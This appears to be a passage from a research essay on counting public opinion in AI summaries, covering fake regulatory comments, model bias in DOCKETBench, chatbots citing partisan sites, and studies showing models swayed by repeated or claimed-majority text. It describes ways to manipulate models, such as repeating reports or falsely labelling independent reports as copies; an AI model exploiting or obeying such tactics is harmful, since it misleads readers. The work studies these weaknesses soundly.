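The net neutrality proceeding can also distort any count across the wider record. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments that people and organisations sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The FCC accounts for 30.6 million of them, and the researchers put the net neutrality proceeding alone at 25 million. A system that tallied every comment to learn what Americans think about regulation would learn mostly about one dispute, in which most of the comments were fake. The researchers reduce the problem by grouping near-identical texts and analysing one representative of each group.

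The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on such comments in 2021. One of its lawyers, Danielle Schulkin, describes it in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). The recommendation distinguishes three kinds of comment that people tend to lump together:

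- Mass comments are identical or nearly identical texts that many real people send, usually because an advocacy group asked them to.
- Computer-generated comments come from software.
- Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who didn't send them.

Falsely attributed comments can mislead an agency about who is speaking as well as how many people are. Schulkin's examples are a non-expert's opinion that appears to come from an expert and a business's opposition that appears to come from local residents. For both computer-generated and mass comments, the recommendation suggests tools such as reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a visitor is human, and software that detects duplicates. It also urges agencies to explain publicly how they handle each kind and to tell people which comments would be most useful.

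According to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, ACUS also advised agencies to welcome identical comments filed as a single comment with many signatures. This solves the problem of the invented city's campaign letter, because one text with 600 signatures preserves both the number of distinct texts and the number of people.

### What a flood of comments is evidence of

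The people who worked on the recommendation agreed that stealing people's names was wrong, but they disagreed about genuine campaigns. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass comments altogether, because rulemaking isn't a vote and thousands of copies add work without adding information. Others said the copies can show what the public values and how willing people will be to comply with a rule. ACUS left the question open and only gave advice on managing the comments agencies receive. In a statement published by Free Press, a coalition of campaigners worried that even this advice might "denigrate" mass comments, and insisted that agencies mustn't treat messages from the public like fraudulent ones.

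The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* makes the fullest case for mass comments. It starts with the Act's word "views," which entitles people to submit more than data and arguments. Many rules depend on values as much as on technical facts. An agency deciding how to use public land, for instance, has to balance recreation and scenery against mining and timber, and people's preferences are relevant to that. Borrowed wording isn't a good reason to ignore a comment, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. A large volume of comments can also alert an agency to resistance it hadn't noticed or to a widespread misunderstanding.

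The essay's example of a misunderstanding is about airbags. During the Clinton administration, many people wrote to the Department of Transportation asking to be allowed to switch off their airbags, largely because of unfounded fears about the danger. The department ran focus groups and concluded that a public information campaign would be better than allowing widespread deactivation. The number of letters mattered because it showed how common the fear was, but it didn't decide the policy.

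The reply that rulemaking isn't a plebiscite therefore misses the point, as the essay says, because nobody claims that it is one. A better reply is that the 600 letters in the invented city prove only that at least 600 residents dislike the charge enough to send a letter. They don't show what share of residents agree, and they are even weaker evidence of how strongly people feel. Sending a ready-made letter may take a minute, while writing one's own takes an evening, and a campaign that emails its members gives only one side the quicker option. A sudden flood of letters may reflect strong feeling, a good mailing list, or both.

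So it seems right to keep mass comments in the count of people and to report them separately, as signatures on a shared text. Fake comments are different, because they are evidence only of the opinion of whoever paid for them. A summariser that has only the texts can't tell the two apart, because a comment that a real person sent through a campaign website looks identical in the record to the same text submitted under a stolen name.

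### Software that sorts consultation responses

The British government's tool Consult, which groups consultation responses into themes, addresses a narrower problem. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about licensing cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. Futurescot reports that the consultation received 2,000 responses.

The tool's developers assessed it in *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) and found it generally good at assigning responses to themes. Digital Government Hub's summary of the assessment, also titled *Consult Evaluation*, gives an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's theme labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the tool found. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of the tool's labels were wrong and it missed about a quarter of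 the correct ones. The errors still had a negligible effect on the ranking of the themes, perhaps because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. Officials needed a median of 23 seconds to review a response.

These results are good enough for listing the most common themes, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether the tool recorded a particular person's point. The test also covers only sorting, so it doesn't show whether rare views survive the later step of summarising. Even a perfect F1 score would not correct any skew in the 2,000 responses. If clinics had encouraged their customers to write in, for example, accurate sorting would have made the skewed result look more authoritative.

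The Scottish Government's analysis, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, gives the number of respondents who chose each answer to the questions with fixed options. It also draws on correspondence and meetings with stakeholders outside the consultation. Using both is reasonable, but a reader needs to know which statements rest on the count and which on the correspondence and meetings. An AI summary could easily attribute both to "respondents".

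### When a model supplies the objections itself

Before any comments exist, an official might ask a chatbot what people will dislike about a draft rule, or a resident might ask for the case against a toll. The model may then answer from its training alone, and nobody can inspect the sample of voices it learned from.

Spangher and colleagues built a test of this, DOCKETBench, from their collection of federal comments. They gave five models the proposed rules from 558 selected proceedings, in effect asking how each rule should change. They then used other models to split the answers into separate claims and compare them with 43,371 claims from real comments on the same rules.

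With the basic prompt, 18 to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim made by a real commenter. A much larger share of their stylistic habits and ways of framing an argument, 65 to 82%, had a human counterpart. The models also commented on 78 to 99% of the provisions in a proposal, while people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few.

A low match isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that identifies a real problem everyone else missed also fails to match. The more telling result comes from cases where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point. The researchers checked whether the two agreed and sorted the results by type of commenter.

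| Model | Agreed most often with | Agreed least often with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | government bodies (68%) | labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5-mini | government bodies (65%) | labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | industry (68%) | labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | government bodies (47%) | labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | government bodies (68%) | expert organisations (40%) |

Unions came last for four of the five models. Some of this reflects real unpopularity, since other human commenters also disagreed with unions relatively often, but the researchers report that the models disagreed with unions even more. The gap was smallest for GPT-5, the most capable model tested. Current models may well do better, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the researchers ran it with little reasoning. But GPT-5 also had the lowest share of claims that matched a real one, so the whole problem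 may not shrink as models improve.

This is probably because each group raises different kinds of concern. In the full collection, law firms write mostly about legal authority and industry mostly about costs, while unions write more about safety than anything else. In the benchmark, three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. GPT-5-mini made procedural arguments 60% of the time, compared with 16% for people. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of human claims but only 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's. People opposed the proposal in 30% of their claims, while GPT-5-mini did so in 5% and mostly recommended changes instead. Someone who relied on the model to predict the public's reaction would expect requests for amendments and might be unprepared for outright opposition.

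Telling a model to write as a union representative or an affected individual helped little. Across seven such roles, the share of model claims that matched a human claim rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of the human claims, but mostly because they wrote several times as many claims. Giving GPT-5 facts and studies taken from comments on other rules worked better, raising its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%. The researchers conclude that the models lack information about what each group cares about, and that instructions can't supply it.

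They suggest that a tool for summarising real comments could have the same bias, and would then give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". DOCKETBench didn't test that. When a union's comment is in the model's input, the safety argument is already there, so the risk is that the model omits it from the summary, which is different from failing to generate it.

### What search returns

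Retrieval should help with missing information, since it gives the model current documents, but it adds its own skew. A search engine can return only what someone has published, and it ranks the results by signals such as relevance to the query, which have little to do with how many people hold a view. An organisation that publishes ten articles a day on a subject can therefore appear in the model's input many times, while a resident with the same opinion and no website cannot appear at all.

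NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how this affects answers about elections. Before the 2026 American midterms, it gave seven chatbots prompts involving twelve partisan sites that imitate local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

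ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, of which 17 cited the sites for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. With so few answers, the order of the other five chatbots could easily change in a second test. NewsGuard built the test around twelve particular sites, so the 48.2% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions about elections lead to such citations. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, which gives it an interest in finding a problem.

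Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test included six of each. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. If that accounts for most of the difference, a chatbot's claim that "most local outlets favour" one candidate would have reflected how much each side published.

A month later, NPR's reporter Huo Jingnan found another network of this kind. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers picked up the sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat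 Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all of them about McCann. The Beacon belongs to a group of 37 sites that a security firm had identified, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. Thirty-seven mastheads may be one source, in the sense that matters for evidence. (How models respond when several documents repeat the same claim is the subject of the next section.)

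Chatbots can resist some bad sources. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test, run with NewsGuard researchers, that used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution. Chatbots probably handle false stories better than skewed samples because a false story can be checked against other reports. Sixteen accurate articles about one candidate's plans contain nothing to refute, so a fact-checking step that examines each document separately won't detect that articles about the opponent are missing.

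### What a count has to state

A headcount is usable when it comes with enough information for readers to tell which group it describes. At a minimum, they need to know who was counted, how those people were reached, and what was removed before counting.

A count of comments and a poll of residents can both be summarized as "most people", so the summary has to specify the group. It also has to specify whether people volunteered or were selected at random, because only random selection gives a known chance of inclusion. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes a case where nobody asked how respondents were chosen. An outfit called Median published a poll that put Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of a rival. Bass cited it as a sign of momentum, then deleted her post when the poll turned out to be fake. A 21-year-old recent college graduate was behind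 it. He could have invented a method as well as a result, but a stated method gives others something to check.

Removals matter just as much, because either dropping or keeping duplicates, anonymous comments or suspected fakes can change the result. If the analyst weighted the responses, the summary should also give the unweighted figure and name the characteristic used for weighting. If the sources came from a search, the summary should say who publishes them and should not treat the number of pages as a number of people.

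A summary for the invented city can include all this in a few lines: "The city received 1,000 comments in an open consultation. Of these, 800 opposed the charge, including 600 copies of one campaign letter. We removed no comments. Nine in ten commenters drive, compared with half of residents. In a separate poll of randomly selected residents, 42% opposed the charge, 48% supported it and 10% were unsure."

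## How models treat repeated reports and claimed majorities

Four articles that repeat the same economist's forecast contain only one forecast. People often fail to allow for this, even when they have noticed it. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles that predicted improvement, each citing a different expert, and a fifth that didn't predict improvement. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

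Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The readers had noticed the repetition, since most could pick out the cited experts from a list, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every one correctly.

Each extra article quoting the same expert may add a little evidence, because a journalist may check the expert's credentials first. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, since students couldn't verify anything. Four sources raised agreement by 12 points and one repeated source raised it by 11. In another version, they first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose separate sources. Those people then gained 20 points of confidence from separate sources and 14 from a single repeated one.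 The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with about 40 people per group, the test could have missed it if people really discounted the repeated source somewhat.

People did much better with articles about a bear on a school campus. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. Readers can evidently discount repetition when it is obvious that only one person saw the event. Reliance on a single source is not obvious in forecasts about taxes or traffic, which are common in policy disputes.

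### Reprints as confirmations

A chatbot that searches the news will often meet the same problem. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, checked 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text at other outlets and found it for 18.9% of them. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the matching articles.

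The researchers also sorted 150 of the matched pairs by the kind of copying involved. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked 70 of the pairs without seeing its labels. News agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, papers with the same owner for 40, syndicated material for 22 and press releases for 8. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing that text before the comparison left the overall figure at 18.9%.

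Metales and colleagues tested how copies of a report affect a model's answer. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, whom no model could know anything about. Four models read reports from invented outlets and then judged each claim true or false. The models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later part of this section covers some newer models. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

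| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three differently worded reports | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
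| Three identical reports and a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three identical reports and a table of their origins | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the acceptance rates measure how much weight the models gave the reports and are weak evidence of whether they can spot lies. Accepting a claim because of one report may be reasonable, but phi4's rate jumped from 0.21 to 0.90 when the same text appeared under two more names, which is much harder to justify. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 was too small to rule out chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could barely raise its rate.

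Forcing a choice between true and false might have exaggerated the effect, so the researchers also ran a version that allowed "unsure". After one report, phi4 answered "true" to 33% of the claims and "unsure" to the rest. After three copies of the report, it answered "true" to 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "true" answers rose from 11% to 59%.

More copies of a report didn't always make models more likely to accept its claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Perhaps ten identical texts start to look like spam. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and the BBC, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be because it would be odd for three rival newsrooms to publish the same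 words.

### More sources or more text?

A model swayed by three reprints of a report could be responding to the number of outlets or to the repeated text. The studies reach different conclusions about which explanation is right, and the answer matters for any remedy.

In the table above, outlets seem to matter most for Llama 3.2, which accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found nearly the opposite in 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), including one the same size as Llama 3.2. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a detail of an invented person, building or organisation, such as the location of a company's headquarters, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private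 individuals and social media users.

When the researchers then showed the social media table twice, every model now favoured it over the government's. The models' preferences shifted by 30 percentage points on average when both copies came from the same user, and by 34 when they came from two different users. But when the researchers listed the two users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than having a majority of sources.

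In one study, the model judged a single uncontested claim, and in the other it chose between two conflicting claims. This difference may explain why the same small model ignored repetition by one outlet in the first study but followed repetition by one user in the second, though neither study tested that explanation.

Dividing the same text into more or fewer records can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only the number of records they occupied. When they split one source's text into four records, four small models gave that source's side 10 to 33 percentage points more probability. When they merged the text of four separate sources into one record, that side lost 9 to 32 points. The effect went in the same direction in a stricter test that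 equalised the number of slots, the labels and the total length. In another test, with invented product campaigns, the effect depended on the model and the order of the texts, and sometimes reversed.

Retrieval systems routinely split long documents, which don't fit well into a search index. If a city's chamber of commerce sends a ten-page objection to a congestion charge and the system stores it as eight pieces, the model may receive four of them alongside one resident's letter. The model could then give the chamber's objection more weight, as if several parties had made it, even though nobody copied it.

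### Pressure without a speaker

Researchers often say a model is conforming to a group when it abandons a correct answer after seeing others disagree. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether this change of answer requires a group. Six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters first answered multiple-choice questions. Hu and Qu then inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, usually the model's second choice, and asked again.

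When the prompt repeated "The answer is B" six times without naming a speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked to double-check. The rate was 57.4% when the lines were attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors. So most of the apparent conformity remained when the repeated answer wasn't attributed to anyone.

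In another of the study's experiments, asserting an answer once in the prompt was apparently enough to sway the two models tested, and further copies weakened the effect, as with the ten reprints above. A single bare line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six copies of it overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the rate instead rose from 51.3% for one to 62.7% for six. The prompt's description of the text also mattered. In a related test, the same six lines overturned about 99% of correct answers when the prompt called them a retrieved reference and 52% when it called them an unrelated random string.

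*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models discount exact repetitions heavily. If so, reworded copies may mislead stronger models more than exact ones do. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three identical ones. But for the small models in Hu and Qu's study, rewording made almost no difference (65.9% against 66.5%). Anyone with a chatbot can now produce ten versions of a press release in a minute, so a model that discounts only identical text has limited protection.

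### Telling a model that the reports share a source

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the copying. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly responded to a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly. It had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, and three reprints amount to one report, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%, but acceptance fell to zero for both true and false claims.

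The forced choice partly explains this. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that carried the note, which is a sensible response to one unverified report about a stranger. But it also accepted only 36% of differently worded reports, down from 100%, when a note called them rewrites of one story. A false note that copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. Someone who wanted to suppress a true story could exploit this by labelling accurate, separate reports as copies of a press release.

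Schuster and colleagues gave models general instructions to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually failed to restore the models' original preferences. They got better results by training one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the model's preference for government sources.

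The newest models can account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes it exactly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models 2,976 puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources produced three reports apiece, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, so probability theory gave one correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of that answer on all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, giving three agreeing reports the weight of about 2.9 separate reports when they were pure copies.

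The researchers then added an instruction to count each source once, using only its earliest report. This rule is right for pure copies, and it brought Haiku much closer to the correct answer. But it discards good evidence when reports from one source have unrelated errors, and in that case it made Haiku, Opus and Sol all less accurate. In the intermediate case, with a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.7 independent ones in this puzzle, so counting them as either three or one is wrong. Opus and Sol were already right without the instruction, so it could not improve their answers.

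News articles don't state how correlated they are. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435. Those misses weren't really mistakes, because the models no longer had the numbers needed for the calculation. Opus still came fairly close, weighting three agreeing reports as 1.86 when the exact figure was 1.70. For the best models, the difficulty now seems to be finding out how reports are related rather than doing the arithmetic.

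### Removing the copies first

Software can also remove copies before the model gets the articles. Metales and colleagues grouped articles that appeared to copy one another into chains and gave the model only the earliest report in each chain. They tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Phi4 accepted 57% of the copied false claims when given every report and 9% when given one report per chain. Llama 3.2's rate fell from 56% to 7%.

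The figures for copies somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same detector to find those chains. The test with reworded copies avoids that problem. In that test, phi4's acceptance fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter added invented details to look like a separate reporter. Phi4 also accepted slightly fewer true claims, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's drop was 10 points, because repetition had led it to accept many true claims too. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least in a simpler simulation, as expected of a model that accepts most claims after a single report.

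Detecting the chains is the hard part. A comparison of wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. A second test checks whether a later report contains names, places or figures that the earlier one lacks. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4, but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Comparing texts also cannot expose two outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately.

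A system that mechanically applies the long-standing newsroom rule of requiring two sources can accept copied lies and reject true claims. A detector that catches 92% of copies has a 57% chance of missing at least one copy out of ten (1 − 0.92^10, if its misses are unrelated), and one missed copy looks like a second source. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate chains of reports admitted 57% of the copied lies. It also rejected the half of true claims that only one source had reported. Metales and colleagues conclude that a system should consider whether reports are independent when it judges a claim, but can't use independence as a substitute for judgement.

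### Claimed majorities and claimed experts

In the cases so far, the model received the reports separately. An *appeal to consensus*, which offers wide agreement as a reason to accept a claim, often replaces those reports with a phrase such as "most economists agree". The model then has only a single statement about what many people believe.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) added sentences of this kind to yes-or-no questions, for example that nine domain experts had all answered "no". They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The claimed answer was randomly right half the time, so it carried no information. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine people or systems had supposedly given it.

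| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

A claimed group of nine friends had about the same effect as a claimed group of nine language models. Even without a claimed group, the models got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so claimed language models added at most about 6 points to that error rate and claimed experts added roughly 25. On moral questions, the models got 13 to 38% wrong without a group, though "wrong" meant only that the answer differed from the dataset's label. Claimed experts still had a lot of influence on moral questions, where it is least clear what they would be experts in.

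Other studies find weaker effects of authority. Famous agency names didn't raise acceptance of reprints. In Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), labelling one of several peers a "team leader" or "research director" raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to only 20.6%. However, "team leader" is weaker evidence than "domain expert" that a peer knows the answer to an exam question, because it indicates rank rather than expertise.

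### Does following the majority help?

Following a majority isn't a fault if the majority is usually right. Qu and colleagues measured how often peers mislead models and how often they correct them. Four open-weight models each answered a question, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5% when all six were right. The researchers conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

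That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. In the "split" condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most support. This probably helped the models correct mistakes and left less room for improvement when all six peers were right. Hu and Qu, who used the same pool of questions and included the same four models, used a plain request to double-check as the baseline for both directions. Six bare assertions of a wrong answer raised harmful changes by 56 percentage points, and six assertions of the right answer raised helpful changes by 55, so the asymmetry almost disappears.

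Models also varied widely around the average. In Qu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed unanimous peers, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and fixing 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B mostly kept its first answer, whether it was right or wrong; the corresponding rates were 18.4% and 5.0%.

Whether such deference helps depends on how reliable the group is. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on its own and responds to unanimous peers at the average rates above, 62.9% and 51.5%, and that the peers are no more likely to be right on the questions the model gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Deferring to them then raises the model's accuracy only if they are right more than about 74% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 92%. A more accurate model therefore needs a more reliable majority, and in a chat it usually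 has no information about the majority's record.

A majority can also lose to one well-presented dissenter. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked each model for its own. They measured the influence of one source, the analyst, with a *source preference index*:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

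An index of 0 means the model's estimate equals the others' average, and an index of 1 means it equals the analyst's. In the invented city, if three sources expect the charge to cut traffic by 5%, the analyst expects 15%, and the model answers 12%, then the index is (12 − 5) ÷ (15 − 5), or 0.7.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone and gave only a bare number, the models stayed close to the others. When the analyst also described a plausible method and statistics, the index rose to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for Qwen 32B. This needn't be a mistake, because a count loses much of its value once somebody supplies reasons. But impossible statistics had nearly the same effect as valid ones, with an index of 0.67 for Opus and 0.48 for GPT-5.4. (How well models judge the quality of evidence is a question for a later section.)

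These results fit with the conformity studies better than they first appear to. In those studies, the claimed friends, experts, peers and dissenters all gave answers without reasons. A stated majority seems to influence a model most when the model has little other information. The index can't show how this influence changes as the analyst gains allies, because the allies' estimates move the others' average towards the analyst's and make the index less sensitive. Pradhan and Goley therefore mainly compare cases with the same number of allies.

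### Checking an appeal to consensus

Suppose a campaign page in the invented city states that "economists overwhelmingly back the congestion charge". The claim is based on the twelve transport economists from the earlier example, ten of whom expect less traffic. A model that finds this sentence in its search results should establish four things before repeating it.

The page should identify the group that agrees and its size, so that readers can tell whether its members know about the subject. "Economists" here means twelve people who study transport. If the page doesn't identify anyone, the model has only one source, the page itself, for the claim that other people agree. The nine unanimous experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts were unidentified in this way, so a careful answer would have given them about as much weight as one unverified remark.

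The economists forecast traffic, but the page presented their forecast as support for the policy. The model should state exactly which question the group answered and separate it from any conclusion someone else added.

A claim that people "overwhelmingly" hold a view could rest on a random poll, an open call for comments, a petition or the writer's impression. A model that can find the count should report it, along with the method used to get it. If it can't, it should attribute the claim, as in "the campaign says that most economists agree", because the claim has not been verified.

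If several pages repeat the claim, the model should look for where it began. Metales and colleagues list clues that journalists use, including agency credits, common ownership, publication times and shared errors or quotations. The model should also consider whether the economists reached their conclusions independently, since they may all have used one traffic model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out a similar problem when AI systems consult each other. Three agents with the same underlying model or the same search results may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages.

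Putting these questions into a prompt won't be enough for every model. Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, but some also became more sceptical of sound statistics. They conclude that no model became properly selective, though GPT-5.4 came fairly close, with its index falling by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. Using software to remove detectable copies before the model reads them is more dependable and leaves the model with the questions that need judgement.

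An appeal that fails these checks isn't evidence against the claim. If the ten economists all relied on one study, that study may still be right, and the model should give their forecast the weight one study deserves. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistakenly rejected true claims because the reports of them shared a source.

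## How a summary divides its space among opposing views

Suppose the invented city's AI system must summarize all 1,000 comments on the congestion charge in ten sentences. Opponents sent 800, of which 600 were copies of one letter. Supporters sent 200 but made six distinct arguments, while opponents made four. Researchers have proposed three main rules for dividing the sentences between the two sides, and the rules produce very different splits.

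### Three rules for ten sentences

*Proportional representation* gives each side a share of the summary equal to its share of the input. If side k sent n_k of the n comments, its share of the sentences, s_k, should be

s_k = n_k / n

In the city, that means eight sentences against the charge and two for it.

*Equal representation* gives every side the same share of the summary, whatever its share of the input. With K sides,

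s_k = 1 / K

so each side gets five sentences.

*Equal coverage* concerns arguments instead of space. If side k made a_k distinct arguments and the summary includes c_k of them, then

c_k / a_k

should be the same for every side. A summary that covers half of each side's arguments has two against and three for. One that covers all ten has four against and six for, so the side that sent a fifth of the comments gets most of the points.

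The table shows which rules each of four possible summaries satisfies. In the first three, each sentence contains at most one argument. In the fourth, eight sentences discuss two arguments against, and two sentences list three arguments for.

| Sentences (against, for) | Arguments included (against, for) | Proportional? | Equal representation? | Equal coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 4 of 4, 2 of 6 | Yes | No | No |
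| 5, 5 | 4 of 4, 5 of 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 2, 3 | 2 of 4, 3 of 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 8, 2 | 2 of 4, 3 of 6 | Yes | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, almost any division of space can satisfy equal coverage, because a sentence can develop one argument or list several. Proportional and equal representation conflict unless the input is balanced, which can depend on an earlier decision about how to count the texts. If the city counts the campaign letter as one text, it has 201 texts against and 200 for, and both rules give each side five sentences.

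Proportional representation suits readers who want to know the mix of views in the comments, and it is useful only if that mix matters. Equal representation suits readers who want to understand a dispute between two sides and don't care how many people are on each. But the division of space depends on who lists the sides. If ten commenters want the charge to apply only to lorries and the city treats them as a third side, they get a third of the summary. Equal coverage suits readers who want the full range of reasons. It requires a count of distinct arguments, and different models produced widely different counts in Najera and colleagues' test.

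### From selecting tweets to covering arguments

The first two rules came into research on summaries when most software still built a summary by copying whole sentences or posts. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) ran eight such programs on three sets of tweets and checked who had written the 50 tweets each program selected. In one set, about the allergy drug Claritin, women had written 62% of the tweets. One program, DSDR, picked 31 tweets by women and 19 by men from that set, which is exactly proportional but not equal.

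Dash and colleagues also tested a looser version of proportionality, borrowed from American rules on discrimination in hiring, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Another program picked 33 tweets by women and 17 by men, or 1.32% of the women's tweets and 1.11% of the men's. The ratio of those rates is 84%, so the summary passed the looser test but failed both strict ones. In a ten-comment selection for the invented city, only an eight-to-two split would pass even the looser test. They didn't recommend any one of these standards, because different uses may need different ones.

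The Claritin tweets also show a weakness of dividing space by group. An earlier analysis had found that women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, and men did not. Equal representation would have cut the women's tweets from 31 to 25, leaving less room for the reports patients would most want to see.

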